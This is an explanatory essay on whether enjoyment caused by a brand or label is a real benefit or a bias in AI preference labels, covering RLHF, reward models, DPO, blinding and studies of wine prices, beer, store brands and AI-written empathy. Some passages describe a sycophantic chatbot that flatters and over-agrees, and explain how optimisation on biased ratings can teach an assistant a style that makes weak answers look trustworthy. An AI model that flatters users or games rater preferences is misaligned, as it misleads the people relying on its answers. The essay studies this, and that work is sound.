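# Is enjoyment caused by a brand a real benefit, or a bias to remove from AI training labels?

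## What is brand-induced enjoyment, and what has it to do with training AI?

Brand-induced enjoyment is the extra enjoyment a person gets from a product because of its name, price or description, when the product itself is unchanged. A drinker may like a wine more after hearing that it was expensive, and a shopper may prefer a branded tin of beans to the same beans under the supermarket's own label. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether such people gain something or are only mistaken. The disagreement now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and a name shown above an answer can change those judgments.

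In an invented example, a rater reads an AI assistant's answer without knowing its source and gives it 6 out of 10. She would have given the same text 7 if it had carried the name of a well-known assistant. This one-point gap is a label effect, which is the difference in rating or choice between the same item shown with and without a given label.

Experiments have produced similar gaps. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 173 people a choice between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and a poor energy grade, the other with three stars and a good energy grade. Both were the same model, GPT-4o mini, under the same made-up name. People who picked the five-star version reported a median satisfaction of 6.00, against 5.33 for the others, and also rated its quality higher (5.33 against 5.00). Participants chose their own version, though, so the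 two groups may have differed from the start.

Studies in which the researchers set the label avoid that problem. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated written advice. Advice labelled as human-written scored 3.91 on average, against 3.60 for advice labelled as AI-written, but the true author affected ratings much more than the stated one. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the label "Expert" raised the rated quality of AI-written advice by about half a standard deviation compared with no label, but barely changed the ratings of advice in the experts' own style.

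The effect of a label needs to be measured case by case, because some labels have very little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people they were talking to an AI changed their warmth towards the chatbot by less than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, although nearly all of them remembered the label afterwards. Perhaps most had already assumed it was an AI.

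### Rating, experience and well-being

Saying that the rater "liked it more with the name on" combines three claims: that her rating rose, that her felt experience improved because the answer was more pleasant or reassuring to read, and that her well-being (how good her life or experience is for her) increased. Each claim can be true without the next, but a company that tracks satisfaction scores can mistake a higher rating for greater well-being.

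Suppose the rater thinks that this assistant is usually right, so the answer is probably better than it looks to her, and she gives it a 7. She has estimated its accuracy, but she may have read the text with the same mild boredom as before. Or she may simply not want to mark down a respected name. In both cases, the brand changed her rating without changing her experience of reading the answer.

There is some evidence that a label can change how people rate a chatbot's responses without changing how the conversation feels to them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and over-agrees. A label disclosing the impact of such a system slightly lowered their ratings of response quality (by 0.14 of a standard deviation), but did not detectably lower their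 sense of being understood, validated and cared for. Both measures are self-reports, so the study did not observe experience directly. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a quality score as a measure of how the conversation felt.

Now suppose that the experience really did improve. The name reassured her and she enjoyed the answer, but it contained a mistake about the dose of a medicine, and she is worse off after acting on it. The example is realistic. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave low-accuracy AI answers an average score of 3.66 and doctors' answers 3.42, with no significant difference between them. Their ratings were almost no help in telling whether the advice was sound. People also sometimes give low scores to blunt, correct answers that help them.

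Harm of this kind makes it easy to see that enjoyment and well-being can differ. The case is harder to judge when the answer is good, the brand name adds a little pleasure and no harm follows. Theories of well-being disagree about whether that pleasure counts as a benefit without further conditions.

### How a rating becomes part of an assistant

An AI assistant starts out as a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers then adjust it using people's judgments, mostly by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of RLHF that became standard.

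Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to a range of prompts, then trained GPT-3, a language model, to imitate them. The contractors also ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt. Each recorded judgment that one answer is better than another is called a preference label. The team used labels on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate an answer to a given prompt. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure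 fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

The step from choices to numbers usually rests on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance of preference, a lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training a reward model means running this backwards. The developers have the choices, and they look for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If people prefer one kind of answer to another 73 times in 100, the reward model comes to score it about one unit higher, whatever the reason for the preference was. (These units are not points on the rater's ten-point scale.)

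The rater in the example gave a score, while most training uses comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a simple way to turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with one that scored lower. Suppose a rival answer scored 6. Without the brand name, the answer in the example also scores 6, so the two tie and no preference is recorded. With the name, it scores 7 and is recorded as the better answer.

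The reward model normally scores the text of an answer without the name shown above it. If the well-known name always appeared on that assistant's own answers, its extra wins would coincide with the assistant's writing habits, such as its headings, its length or its confident first sentence, and the reward model could attach the extra reward only to those features. If the experimenter had put the name on answers at random, whatever their source, the extra wins would match no feature of the text and would mostly add noise. A label effect therefore shapes an assistant most when the label regularly appears with a particular style.

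The belief can also come from something other than a brand name. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people watched videos that made a simulated self-driving car look either safe or unsafe, then gave preference labels about its driving. The beliefs they formed about the car's abilities significantly changed the preferences they gave.

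Many developers now leave out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the goal that RLHF already had: earn as much reward as possible without drifting far from a reference model, usually the assistant as it stood before this stage. A number β sets how heavily drift counts against the reward. The ideal assistant for that goal has a known form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

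(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward / β).

Solving this for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the assistant's probability for the answer to the reference model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels, leaving only probabilities that the developer can compute. The developer can therefore train the assistant directly on the preference labels. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

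Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler to run, but it still has a reward, implicit in the assistant's own probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO inherits the problem of whose preferences count, because it changes the form of the reward without adding any theory to address that problem. The extra point likewise reaches the assistant with or without DPO.

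### Blinding

The obvious remedy is blinding, which means hiding an item's source, brand or price from the person who judges it. Tasters in a blind test drink from unmarked glasses. Patients in a blinded drug trial do not know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, and in a double-blind trial the staff who treat them do not know either.

The best-known blind test of AI systems is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side and votes for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is difficult to get a large crowd to score answers on the same scale. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) it discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes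 a four-day event that used the same format, held at a language-model conference in San Francisco and online.

Hiding a model's name from raters removes the name's influence on their judgments but leaves every other influence in place. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.26 million blind Arena votes on models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs of models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In their explanation, a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches her threshold for acceptable quality. That threshold may have risen as people got used to better systems, or voters may have become quicker to spot flaws. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024. So even a blind score of 6 out of 10 depends on what else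 the rater has been reading that year, and is not a neutral measure of the answer's worth.

Developers now use AI systems to judge part of their preference data, but this does not remove the effect. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names on texts by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Gemini's preference for whichever text was labelled Claude rose from 11% to 51%.

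### Value or error

On one view, the extra point is value that the rater receives. She enjoyed the answer more, which is part of what products are for, and her enjoyment is real even if a belief caused it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that patients can really benefit from a sham treatment. Such effects can go beyond mood. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people who believed an AI was helping them did a task better and faster, although the AI was fake and even when the experimenters had told them to expect poor results. Someone who holds this view can add that every judgment is made in some context. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than finding them ready-made.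 If so, anyone who calls the unlabelled 6 the true score and the 7 a distortion needs to argue for it.

On the opposing view, the extra point is an error that training should not copy. The rater was asked to judge the answer, and the answer was the same both times, so at least one of her two scores is wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues for the claim in its title and includes a small survey in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved average scores by 17.7 points out of 100. The survey had fifteen participants and two pairs of prompts, only one of which gave a significant result, so it is little more than an illustration. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) raises the broader worry that the circumstances in which developers collect preferences shape the signal in ways that current safeguards do not address. Kosch and colleagues also partly support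 this view, since they warn that descriptions of a system can bias user studies by creating expectations.

The two views are partly compatible, because someone can accept that the name gave the rater something of value and still doubt that training can pass it on. Her pleasure came from the name, which a new assistant trained on her label will not carry. The assistant can learn only the writing style that went with the name. That style may please its users in the same way, or it may only make weak answers look trustworthy.

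When ratings are used only to measure, a mistake about the extra point just means that someone reads a 7 where a 6 belonged. Optimisation can greatly magnify the mistake, as the formula behind DPO shows. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and raters prefer the one in the familiar style 73 times in 100, which is a lead of one unit of reward. With β at 1, the ideal assistant would produce the two in the same proportion, 73 to 27. With β at 0.1, it would favour the familiar style by e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes towards it, so a mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in the assistant. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book, Lambert argues that the single reward number also reflects the rater's psychology, the interface and the framing, and that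 heavy optimisation amplifies any resulting bias.

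## Do people really enjoy the branded version more, or only say so?

People can rate a branded product higher without enjoying it more, so ratings alone can't show whether the extra enjoyment is real. In the best-known attempt to find other evidence, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008, *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*) gave twenty people sips of Cabernet Sauvignon in a brain scanner and identified each wine by its price. The tasters thought they were comparing five wines, at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle, but there were only three. One wine appeared at both $5 and $45, and another at both $10 and $90. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *or, at least, wines by their price tags*, the researchers told the tasters, as a cover story, that the study was about how sampling time affects flavour.

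The tasters rated the same wine as more pleasant when it carried the higher price. Activity also rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that many neuroscientists link to how pleasant an experience is. About eight weeks later, the same people tasted the wines again without prices, and Plassmann and colleagues report that the tasters found no differences between the wines. Caltech's press release, *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, differs slightly, reporting that they rated the cheapest wine highest. In both accounts, ratings no longer rose with price once the prices were removed.

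### What the brain signal can show

The scanner tracked blood oxygen, which changes in a part of the brain as that part becomes more active. *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that the scans add little, because earlier studies had already asked people which wine they liked best and nobody seriously suspects the tasters of lying.

*The Effects of Expectations on Perception* (Williams, 2007), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, describes several ways that knowing the brand can change even an honest answer. Drinkers may choose the beer they think is the "right" one to please the experimenter, or the one they usually buy to stay consistent with their self-image. Their memory of the taste may also change before they answer. People may not notice that they are doing any of this, so asking them to be sincere would not help.

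Brain activity during the sip is some evidence against these explanations, because it comes before the taster gives her rating. But it doesn't measure pleasure directly. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* points out that neuroscientists read activity in the orbitofrontal cortex as pleasure partly because it correlates with the pleasure people report, so the scan depends partly on the kind of report it was meant to check. That study compared wines with more and less alcohol, chosen to be equally pleasant, and found no difference in orbitofrontal activity, although activity did differ in two other regions. This fits the idea that orbitofrontal activity follows liking, but the tasters rated their own liking.

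The brain's valuation areas respond both to rewards a person expects and to rewards she is experiencing. A taster who has just read "$90" expects something good, so activity in these areas while she drinks could reflect that expectation as well as her enjoyment.

Two of the paper's co-authors drew different conclusions in public. Baba Shiv, a marketing professor, told Stanford News in 2008 that price "is changing people's experiences with a product". The experiment supports the more careful view of Antonio Rangel, an economist. He said in Caltech's release that, strictly speaking, the paper's only hard finding was the stronger activity in that one region. He found it difficult to believe that the experience itself had stayed the same, but said the team had no hard evidence on that point.

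### Repeating the wine experiment

Nine years later an overlapping team repeated the experiment with thirty people. *How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants took tiny sips of identical wines at different stated prices, from €3 to €18, and again rated the wines higher when the price was higher. Participants had to pay for the wine on some trials but not on others. This made no difference to the ratings, so the tasters were probably not just persuading themselves that they had spent their money well.

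Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether brain activity could explain the effect of price on ratings. They looked for areas where price predicted activity during the sip, where that activity predicted the rating even after adjusting for price, and where adjusting for the activity weakened the link between price and rating. They found this pattern in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which respond to many kinds of reward, and in a frontal area that other studies link to the control of emotion. Activity in these areas explained only part of the effect. Because the researchers set the price but only observed the brain, they could not prove that the activity produced the ratings. Their results are still stronger evidence of a link between the two than the 2008 study provided.

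Participants in a scanner sip wine through a plastic tube and have little except the price to go on. *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment held instead at a public open night at the University of Basel. Each of the 140 visitors tasted six small glasses, trying three Italian reds once without a price and once with one. The wines sold for 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs a bottle. The researchers always showed the true price for the middle wine, but randomly assigned visitors to see the cheap wine at either 10 francs or a false 40, and the expensive wine at either 65 francs or a false 16.

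On a scale from 1 to 6, the cheap wine's average pleasantness rating rose from 2.53 at its true price to 3.04 at a falsely high one, a gain of about a third of a standard deviation. The expensive wine's rating fell from 2.60 to 2.36 when it was given a falsely low price, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the evidence for the gain is weak. Werner and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.02, which would be just under 0.05 in the usual two-sided test. They made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and they call for replication. They also did not ask visitors what they thought the study was about, so they can't rule out that some realised they were drinking the same wine twice.

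The visitors also rated intensity of taste, and these ratings are better evidence of whether they were only being polite. When no price was shown, they rated the more expensive wines as more intense (2.73, 3.22 and 3.72), so they could taste differences between the wines. The false prices had no detectable effect on intensity ratings. Plassmann and colleagues had also found that price changed ratings of pleasantness but not intensity. If tasters had been raising all their ratings of a supposedly expensive wine to please the researchers, their intensity ratings should probably have gone up too.

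The Basel figures and the scanner figures conflict on whether high prices raise ratings or low prices lower them. In the scanner study by Schmidt and colleagues, the wines averaged 5.21 with an €18 price and 4.19 with a €3 price. When participants rated them without prices a week later, the average was 5.03. The difference between 5.21 and 5.03 was not statistically significant, and almost all of the effect came from the low price lowering the ratings. Medical researchers call harm from a bad expectation a nocebo effect, the counterpart of a placebo effect, and *Half-Blind Tasting* (2020) applies both terms to prices and packaging. In Basel, each wine scored the same with a low price as with no price (2.53 for the cheap wine and 2.36 for the expensive one), and only high prices went with higher averages.

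Perhaps a price of 10 or 16 francs puts drinkers off less than €3 does, or perhaps the week's delay and the change of setting in the scanner study altered the ratings people gave when they saw no price. The disagreement affects whether the effect counts as a benefit. If a prestigious label adds enjoyment, the buyer gains something, but if a modest label reduces enjoyment, the prestigious one only spares her that loss. Researchers can't tell which is happening unless the experiment includes an unlabelled glass.

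### Learning before or after the first sip

Lee, Frederick and Ariely found a way to separate taste from judgment without brain scans. For *Try It, You'll Like It* (2006), they offered pub customers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a regular beer and "MIT Brew", which was the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*, nearly 400 customers took part in three similar experiments, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The "blind" group chose without knowing about the vinegar. The "before" group learned about it before drinking. The "after" group learned about it after drinking but before giving their verdict.

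The timing works as a test because the "before" and "after" groups know exactly the same thing when they choose. Suppose that knowing about vinegar puts people off in general, as a fact that they weigh against the beer whatever it tasted like. Call this effect on judgment J. Suppose that knowing also makes the beer taste worse while they drink it, and call that effect T. If the two simply add up, then, compared with the blind group,

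change in the "after" group = J

change in the "before" group = J + T.

The difference between the two groups is T, the part of the effect that occurs during drinking. If knowing about the vinegar only lowered people's opinion of the beer, without changing how it tasted to them, T would be zero, because it would not matter when they found out.

The timing mattered a good deal. In the first two experiments, most of the blind and "after" groups preferred the vinegar beer, but the "before" group did not. In the third, which used a different regular beer, the blind and "after" groups split roughly evenly, and the "before" group again liked the vinegar beer less. Learning about the vinegar after tasting lowered preference slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second and third experiments, customers chose which beer to have a full glass of, so those who chose the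 vinegar beer after hearing about it were willing to drink more of it knowing what was in it. In the third, they also had to add the vinegar themselves.

Williams raises several difficulties. The names may have given the drinkers information, because the blind and "after" groups heard only that one beer was Budweiser and the other was MIT Brew, which sounds interesting. Some customers complained that Budweiser did not deserve to be called beer. The "before" group knew that MIT Brew was just Budweiser with vinegar in it. People also react differently to the same fact. When the researchers asked a separate group, about 20% thought that vinegar would improve a beer. Those who expected an unpleasant drink may also have swallowed it quickly to avoid the flavour.

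That last possibility is a serious problem for Williams, who wants to know whether expectation alters perception directly or through attention. It matters less to whether people's enjoyment really changed. A drinker who gulps down a beer without tasting it enjoys it less than one who lingers over it, so she is reporting accurately if she says she enjoyed it less.

A more damaging possibility is that people make up their minds while they drink. Someone in the "after" group may already have settled on the vinegar beer before learning about the vinegar, and may not bother to reconsider. People in the "before" group know about the vinegar while they are deciding, which could affect their judgment without changing the taste. T would then include some judgment as well as some experience. This possibility is realistic, because Williams found in a pilot for his own experiment that many participants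 blurted out a preference before he asked for it.

Williams then ran his own version at a free lemonade stand beside a cycle path in Somerville, Massachusetts. He offered two lemonades, one slightly diluted, and called both "samples of lemonade" so that the names wouldn't reveal the difference. Seventy-five people chose between them. The diluted drink was preferred by 50% of the blind group, 53.8% of the "before" group and 60% of the "after" group, and none of the differences was significant. The experiment did not replicate the beer result, but this is weak evidence against it, because the groups were small and people who stop for a drink on a hot day may not mind extra water. Men's choices did follow the beer pattern, though the "after" group included only five men.

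Almenberg and Dreber (2011) applied the timing test to wine prices. According to Werner and colleagues' summary, hearing a high price before tasting raised women's ratings but not men's. Both follow-ups thus showed differences between men and women. With so few experiments, these differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a label affects everyone in the same way.

### Puzzles and headaches

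Ratings and choices both depend on a person's judgment, but other researchers have measured a product's effect on performance. Shiv, Carmon and Ariely (2005), in *Placebo Effects of Marketing Actions*, sold people an energy drink that was supposed to sharpen the mind, some at the regular price and some at a discount, then gave them puzzles. Those who paid the discounted price solved fewer, although everyone drank the same product. The researchers attributed the gap to people expecting less of the cheaper drink. People can't solve extra puzzles just to be polite, so the scores are better evidence than ratings that something changed besides what people reported. But people may try less hard when they expect less help, and puzzles measure performance, not pleasure. The same limits apply to the experiment with a sham AI helper described earlier.

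Pain is closer to enjoyment, because it is an experience. In *Analgesic Effects of Branding in Treatment of Headaches*, Branthwaite and Cooper (1981) gave women either a real painkiller or a dummy tablet, in either a well-known brand's packaging or a plain packet. The branded tablets relieved headaches better overall, and the brand's advantage was larger among women who took the dummy and among those who regularly used that brand. The women reported their own relief, so the same doubts about self-report apply, but someone treating her own headache has less reason to impress anybody than a guest at a wine tasting.

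These results and the beer experiment make it hard to argue that labels change only what people say. How much labels change enjoyment is much less certain. The wine studies were small or had marginal results, and the literature depends on a fairly small group of researchers. Shiv worked on both the wine scans and the energy drinks, Ariely on both the energy drinks and the beer, and Plassmann on both scanner studies.

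### Tasting without labels

Most people do not like expensive wine better in blind tastings. For *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) collected more than 6,000 blind tastings of 523 wines by 506 people. On average, people enjoyed the more expensive wines slightly less. Werner and colleagues cite two smaller blind-tasting studies that also found no positive link between price and rating, and they found none among their own visitors in Basel. People can be very poor at telling products apart by taste alone. *Half-Blind Tasting* mentions an experiment in which people could not distinguish dog food from pâté.

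These results do not contradict the priced tastings. If an expensive wine is no more pleasant in an unmarked glass but becomes more pleasant when the price is visible, the price must be causing the difference. However, the results do weaken one plausible explanation of the effect. In Caltech's release, Rangel suggests that the brain has only a noisy signal about how good an experience is and improves it with other information, such as price, because price and quality in wine are correlated. But for most drinkers, a higher price does not predict a wine that they would like better blind, so price is a useless or slightly misleading guide to their own taste.

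People with wine training may be an exception. Goldstein and colleagues found some indication that trained tasters rated more expensive wines higher, even blind. Training might help people notice qualities that others miss, or it might teach them to like whatever the market already pays for, such as the intensity that the Basel visitors detected in the more expensive wines but did not prefer. We can't tell which from blind scores, because both would produce the same scores. Either way, a finding of "no better in a blind test" should always be limited to the tasters tested.

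### The supermarket test

Many wine drinkers are easy to sway because they feel unsure of themselves. *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders, 2018) tested foods that people buy every week and think they know. In October 2014, staff at five stores of Mariano's, a Chicago-area supermarket chain, set up free-sample tables where shoppers could blindly compare a product from the chain's own brand, Roundy's, with the leading national brand. The pairs were Roundy's O's and Oreo biscuits, Roundy's Greek yogurt and Chobani, and Roundy's Select ice cream and Breyers. The national brands cost about 37%, 20% and 25% more, respectively.

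Before the tasting, 1,119 shoppers each swiped a loyalty card and answered a few questions. Of these, 81% agreed that Roundy's food was at least as good as the national brands, but only 44% expected to prefer it. They then tried both products without knowing which was which, and 73% preferred Roundy's. When they learned what they had chosen, 83% said they would buy it next time.

The gap between 81% and 44% is odd, because people who think two products are equally good should expect a roughly even split. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that many shoppers may see no difference and name the national brand as a tie-breaker. Most of the wrong predictions also favored the national brand. Of the people who expected to prefer it, 63% chose Roundy's, while only 18% of those who expected to prefer Roundy's chose the national brand.

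This is strong evidence that the shoppers misjudged their own taste, but it doesn't measure enjoyment caused by a brand, because nobody tasted the products with the names showing. If the tasters had known which cookie was the Oreo, it might well have won, and they might really have enjoyed it more.

The researchers used loyalty cards to track what the tasters bought afterwards. Shoppers chose whether to stop at the tasting table, so the researchers could not assign them at random. Instead, they compared the change in the tasters' purchases with the change over the same months among 16,240 customers who had shopped in the same stores on the same days without taking part. This comparison assumes that the two groups' purchases would have moved in parallel without the tasting, and their purchases in the 150 days before the test fit that assumption reasonably well. The sales results cover only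 the 440 of the 1,119 tasters who had bought the kind of product they tasted.

Before the test, Roundy's made up about 8% of these shoppers' purchases in the three categories. In the week after the test, its share rose by 15 percentage points, to 23%. Over the rest of the first month the gain was about 8 points, and over the next four months or so about 2 points. When the researchers divided that last period into four-week blocks, they could no longer detect an effect after eight weeks. The first-week gain was much larger for biscuits (48 points) than for ice cream (22) or yogurt (10).

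Some of the first-week gain came from the sample table reminding people of the product just before they shopped. When the researchers left out shoppers who bought on the day of the tasting, the first-week effect shrank by several points but did not vanish. It was concentrated among people who had preferred Roundy's in the tasting, whereas a reminder alone should have worked on everyone. For yogurt, the researchers also built a model of demand that accounted for prices and which brands were on the shelf. In this model, the tasting made Roundy's more attractive and Chobani less so, closing more than 80% of the gap between them in the first week. After a month, the gap had returned completely or almost completely.

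Bronnenberg and colleagues think the shoppers may have forgotten what a single tasting taught them about their own taste and returned to old habits. They do not rule out that the national brands' continual advertising restored the old preference. Either way, a shopper who goes back to Chobani has lost some accurate knowledge of what she likes, and pays about a fifth more as a result.

Shoppers may also have returned to their old habits for another reason, which the sales figures don't rule out. A shopper may remember that Roundy's won the blind test but still enjoy the familiar brand more at home. The test removed whatever the name adds to her enjoyment, so its result may not hold when she can see the tub. If so, she had a good reason to switch back, because she enjoyed the cheaper product less. In other experiments that Bronnenberg and colleagues cite, shoppers still tended to choose the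 more expensive national brand when told that the store brand was objectively comparable. We would expect this if the name adds something, but it is equally possible that the shoppers didn't believe what they were told.

A follow-up could separate these explanations. Researchers could test whether the returning shoppers remembered which product they had preferred at the table. They could also have people rate both yogurts at home for several weeks, with the labels on. If those who remembered still enjoyed Chobani more, forgetting could not be the full explanation.

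## In what ways can a brand make something more enjoyable?

A brand can make something more enjoyable in at least four ways. It can lead the buyer to believe something true about the product, or something false. It can lift her mood without changing her beliefs. She may also care who made the product, whatever its quality. Each of these could raise her rating by the same amount, but the reasons for calling the increase a benefit or a mistake differ a good deal.

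A parent who buys a child's car seat from a brand with a long safety record worries less while driving than one who buys an unknown brand. She can't crash-test the seat herself, but the brand's record is good evidence that the seat is safe, and the belief that makes her calmer is true.

When a label is swapped, a false belief can produce the same feeling as a true one. The tasters who liked a $5 wine better when told it cost $45 thought they were drinking something expensive. People can tell whether such a belief is true only from facts about the product, not from the feeling. Researchers who swap labels make the belief false on purpose, so the size of the effect in their experiments doesn't show how often the same belief is true in a shop.

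A brand can make something more enjoyable through association, which doesn't depend on any belief about the product. Someone may know that a brand of biscuit is ordinary and still cheer up when she sees the tin, because her grandmother had the same one in her kitchen. Her pleasure doesn't rest on any conclusion about the biscuits, so she isn't wrong about them.

Sometimes the source is part of what a person wants. Someone who owns a landscape by a painter she admires would be upset to learn that it was a perfect copy, even though it would look the same on her wall. A more common example is a letter from a friend, which pleases the reader because her friend wrote to her, not because the signature suggests that the prose is good.

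### Separating the causes

One label effect can combine all of these. Suppose people rate a chocolate 6.0 out of 10 on average in a plain wrapper and 7.5 in the wrapper of an old family firm. Some of the extra 1.5 points may come from expecting better cocoa (B, for belief), some from childhood memories (A, for association) and some from liking to eat something this firm made (S, for source).

Two more groups of tasters would be enough to separate them. The experimenter tells one group, truthfully, that independent tests found the plain and the branded chocolate identical. Quality no longer favours the brand, so any remaining gap is A + S. The experimenter tells the other group that a different company made the chocolate and that a researcher borrowed the family firm's wrapper. Now neither the quality nor the maker favours the branded version, and the gap is A alone. If the gaps come out at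 0.9 and 0.3, then

A = 0.3

S = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

B = 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6.

Dividing B into true and false belief takes other evidence, such as blind tastings or records of faults, because the ratings don't show whether the firm's chocolate is usually better.

The method assumes that the parts add up and that people believe what the experimenter tells them, but many would not. Someone who privately doubts the tests still expects better cocoa, and the method counts her expectation as concern for the source. Telling people that the wrapper is borrowed may also spoil the mood it would otherwise have created.

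Real studies often change several causes at once. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) asked people to rate medical advice under different author labels. They rated advice labelled as a human's 0.27 standard deviations higher on empathy and 0.28 higher on reliability than advice labelled as an AI's. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand. A patient who finds the "human" advice more comforting may value a doctor's concern, or she may trust the advice more.

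### Messages of comfort

Messages of comfort make it easier to tell whether people care about the source itself, because a reader can see almost everything about the message except who sent it and why. By contrast, a car seat can have a hidden fault, and medical advice can be wrong in ways a patient can't detect.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested the effects of a message's true author and its stated author separately. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives, and either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, wrote a reply. When the participants returned to read the reply, the researchers told them that it came from a person or from Bing Chat, regardless of who had really written it. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard.

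The study's open data cover 455 people. A Korean statistics course page, cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, gives a partial eta squared (the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) of 0.047 for the true author and 0.063 for the label. These correspond to gaps of about 0.4 and 0.5 of a standard deviation. The AI label reduced the effect of human-written and AI-written messages by about the same amount. In a University of Southern California press release (2024), Wakslak said that the effects of the author and the label essentially cancel out. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

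The same data fit the explanation that people care who is replying to them. The label made the most difference to how connected people felt to whoever had replied, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and much less difference, about 0.25, to how accurately they thought the reply had captured what they said. If people had used the label mainly as evidence of how good the reply was, we would expect it to have lowered their accuracy ratings by more than that.

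*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every reply and only the stated author varied. People rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped write their "human" reply, and the more they suspected this, the less empathy and support they found in it.

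In the first of these studies, the gap in perceived empathy was 0.34 of a standard deviation. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated the study with a different AI model for a class project and found a larger gap of 0.47 (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, 2025). In her test output, replies labeled human had an average rating of 9.15 out of 10 and replies labeled AI had an average of 8.46, so people still rated the replies highly when they saw the AI label. The replication has not been peer reviewed, and Zhao excluded more than a fifth of her 348 recruits, mostly for failing an attention check.

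Participants in this study knew whether their partner was a human or an AI before they told their story, so they may have told it differently, and the AI would then have written different replies. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the stories before anyone saw a label. Something similar happened in a study of online conversations by Kleinert and colleagues (2026), *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. According to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, people who thought they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner, whether it was really an AI or a human, but they also wrote shorter messages. A label can therefore make a conversation worse by changing what a person puts into it.

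Not every study finds a clear penalty for AI. The experiment on relationship advice described at the start was the second of two in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. In the first, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on perceived quality or on any kind of empathy. The researchers excluded 288 participants who could not recall the label. In the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page, and it affected overall quality (by 0.26 of a standard deviation) and emotional empathy (by 0.21), but not the other two measures.

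The conflict with Rubin and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a result as significant only below p = 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the label's effect would have been significant on all four measures in the second experiment. Participants were also judging advice written for an imagined friend, so no one was showing concern for them personally, whatever the label said.

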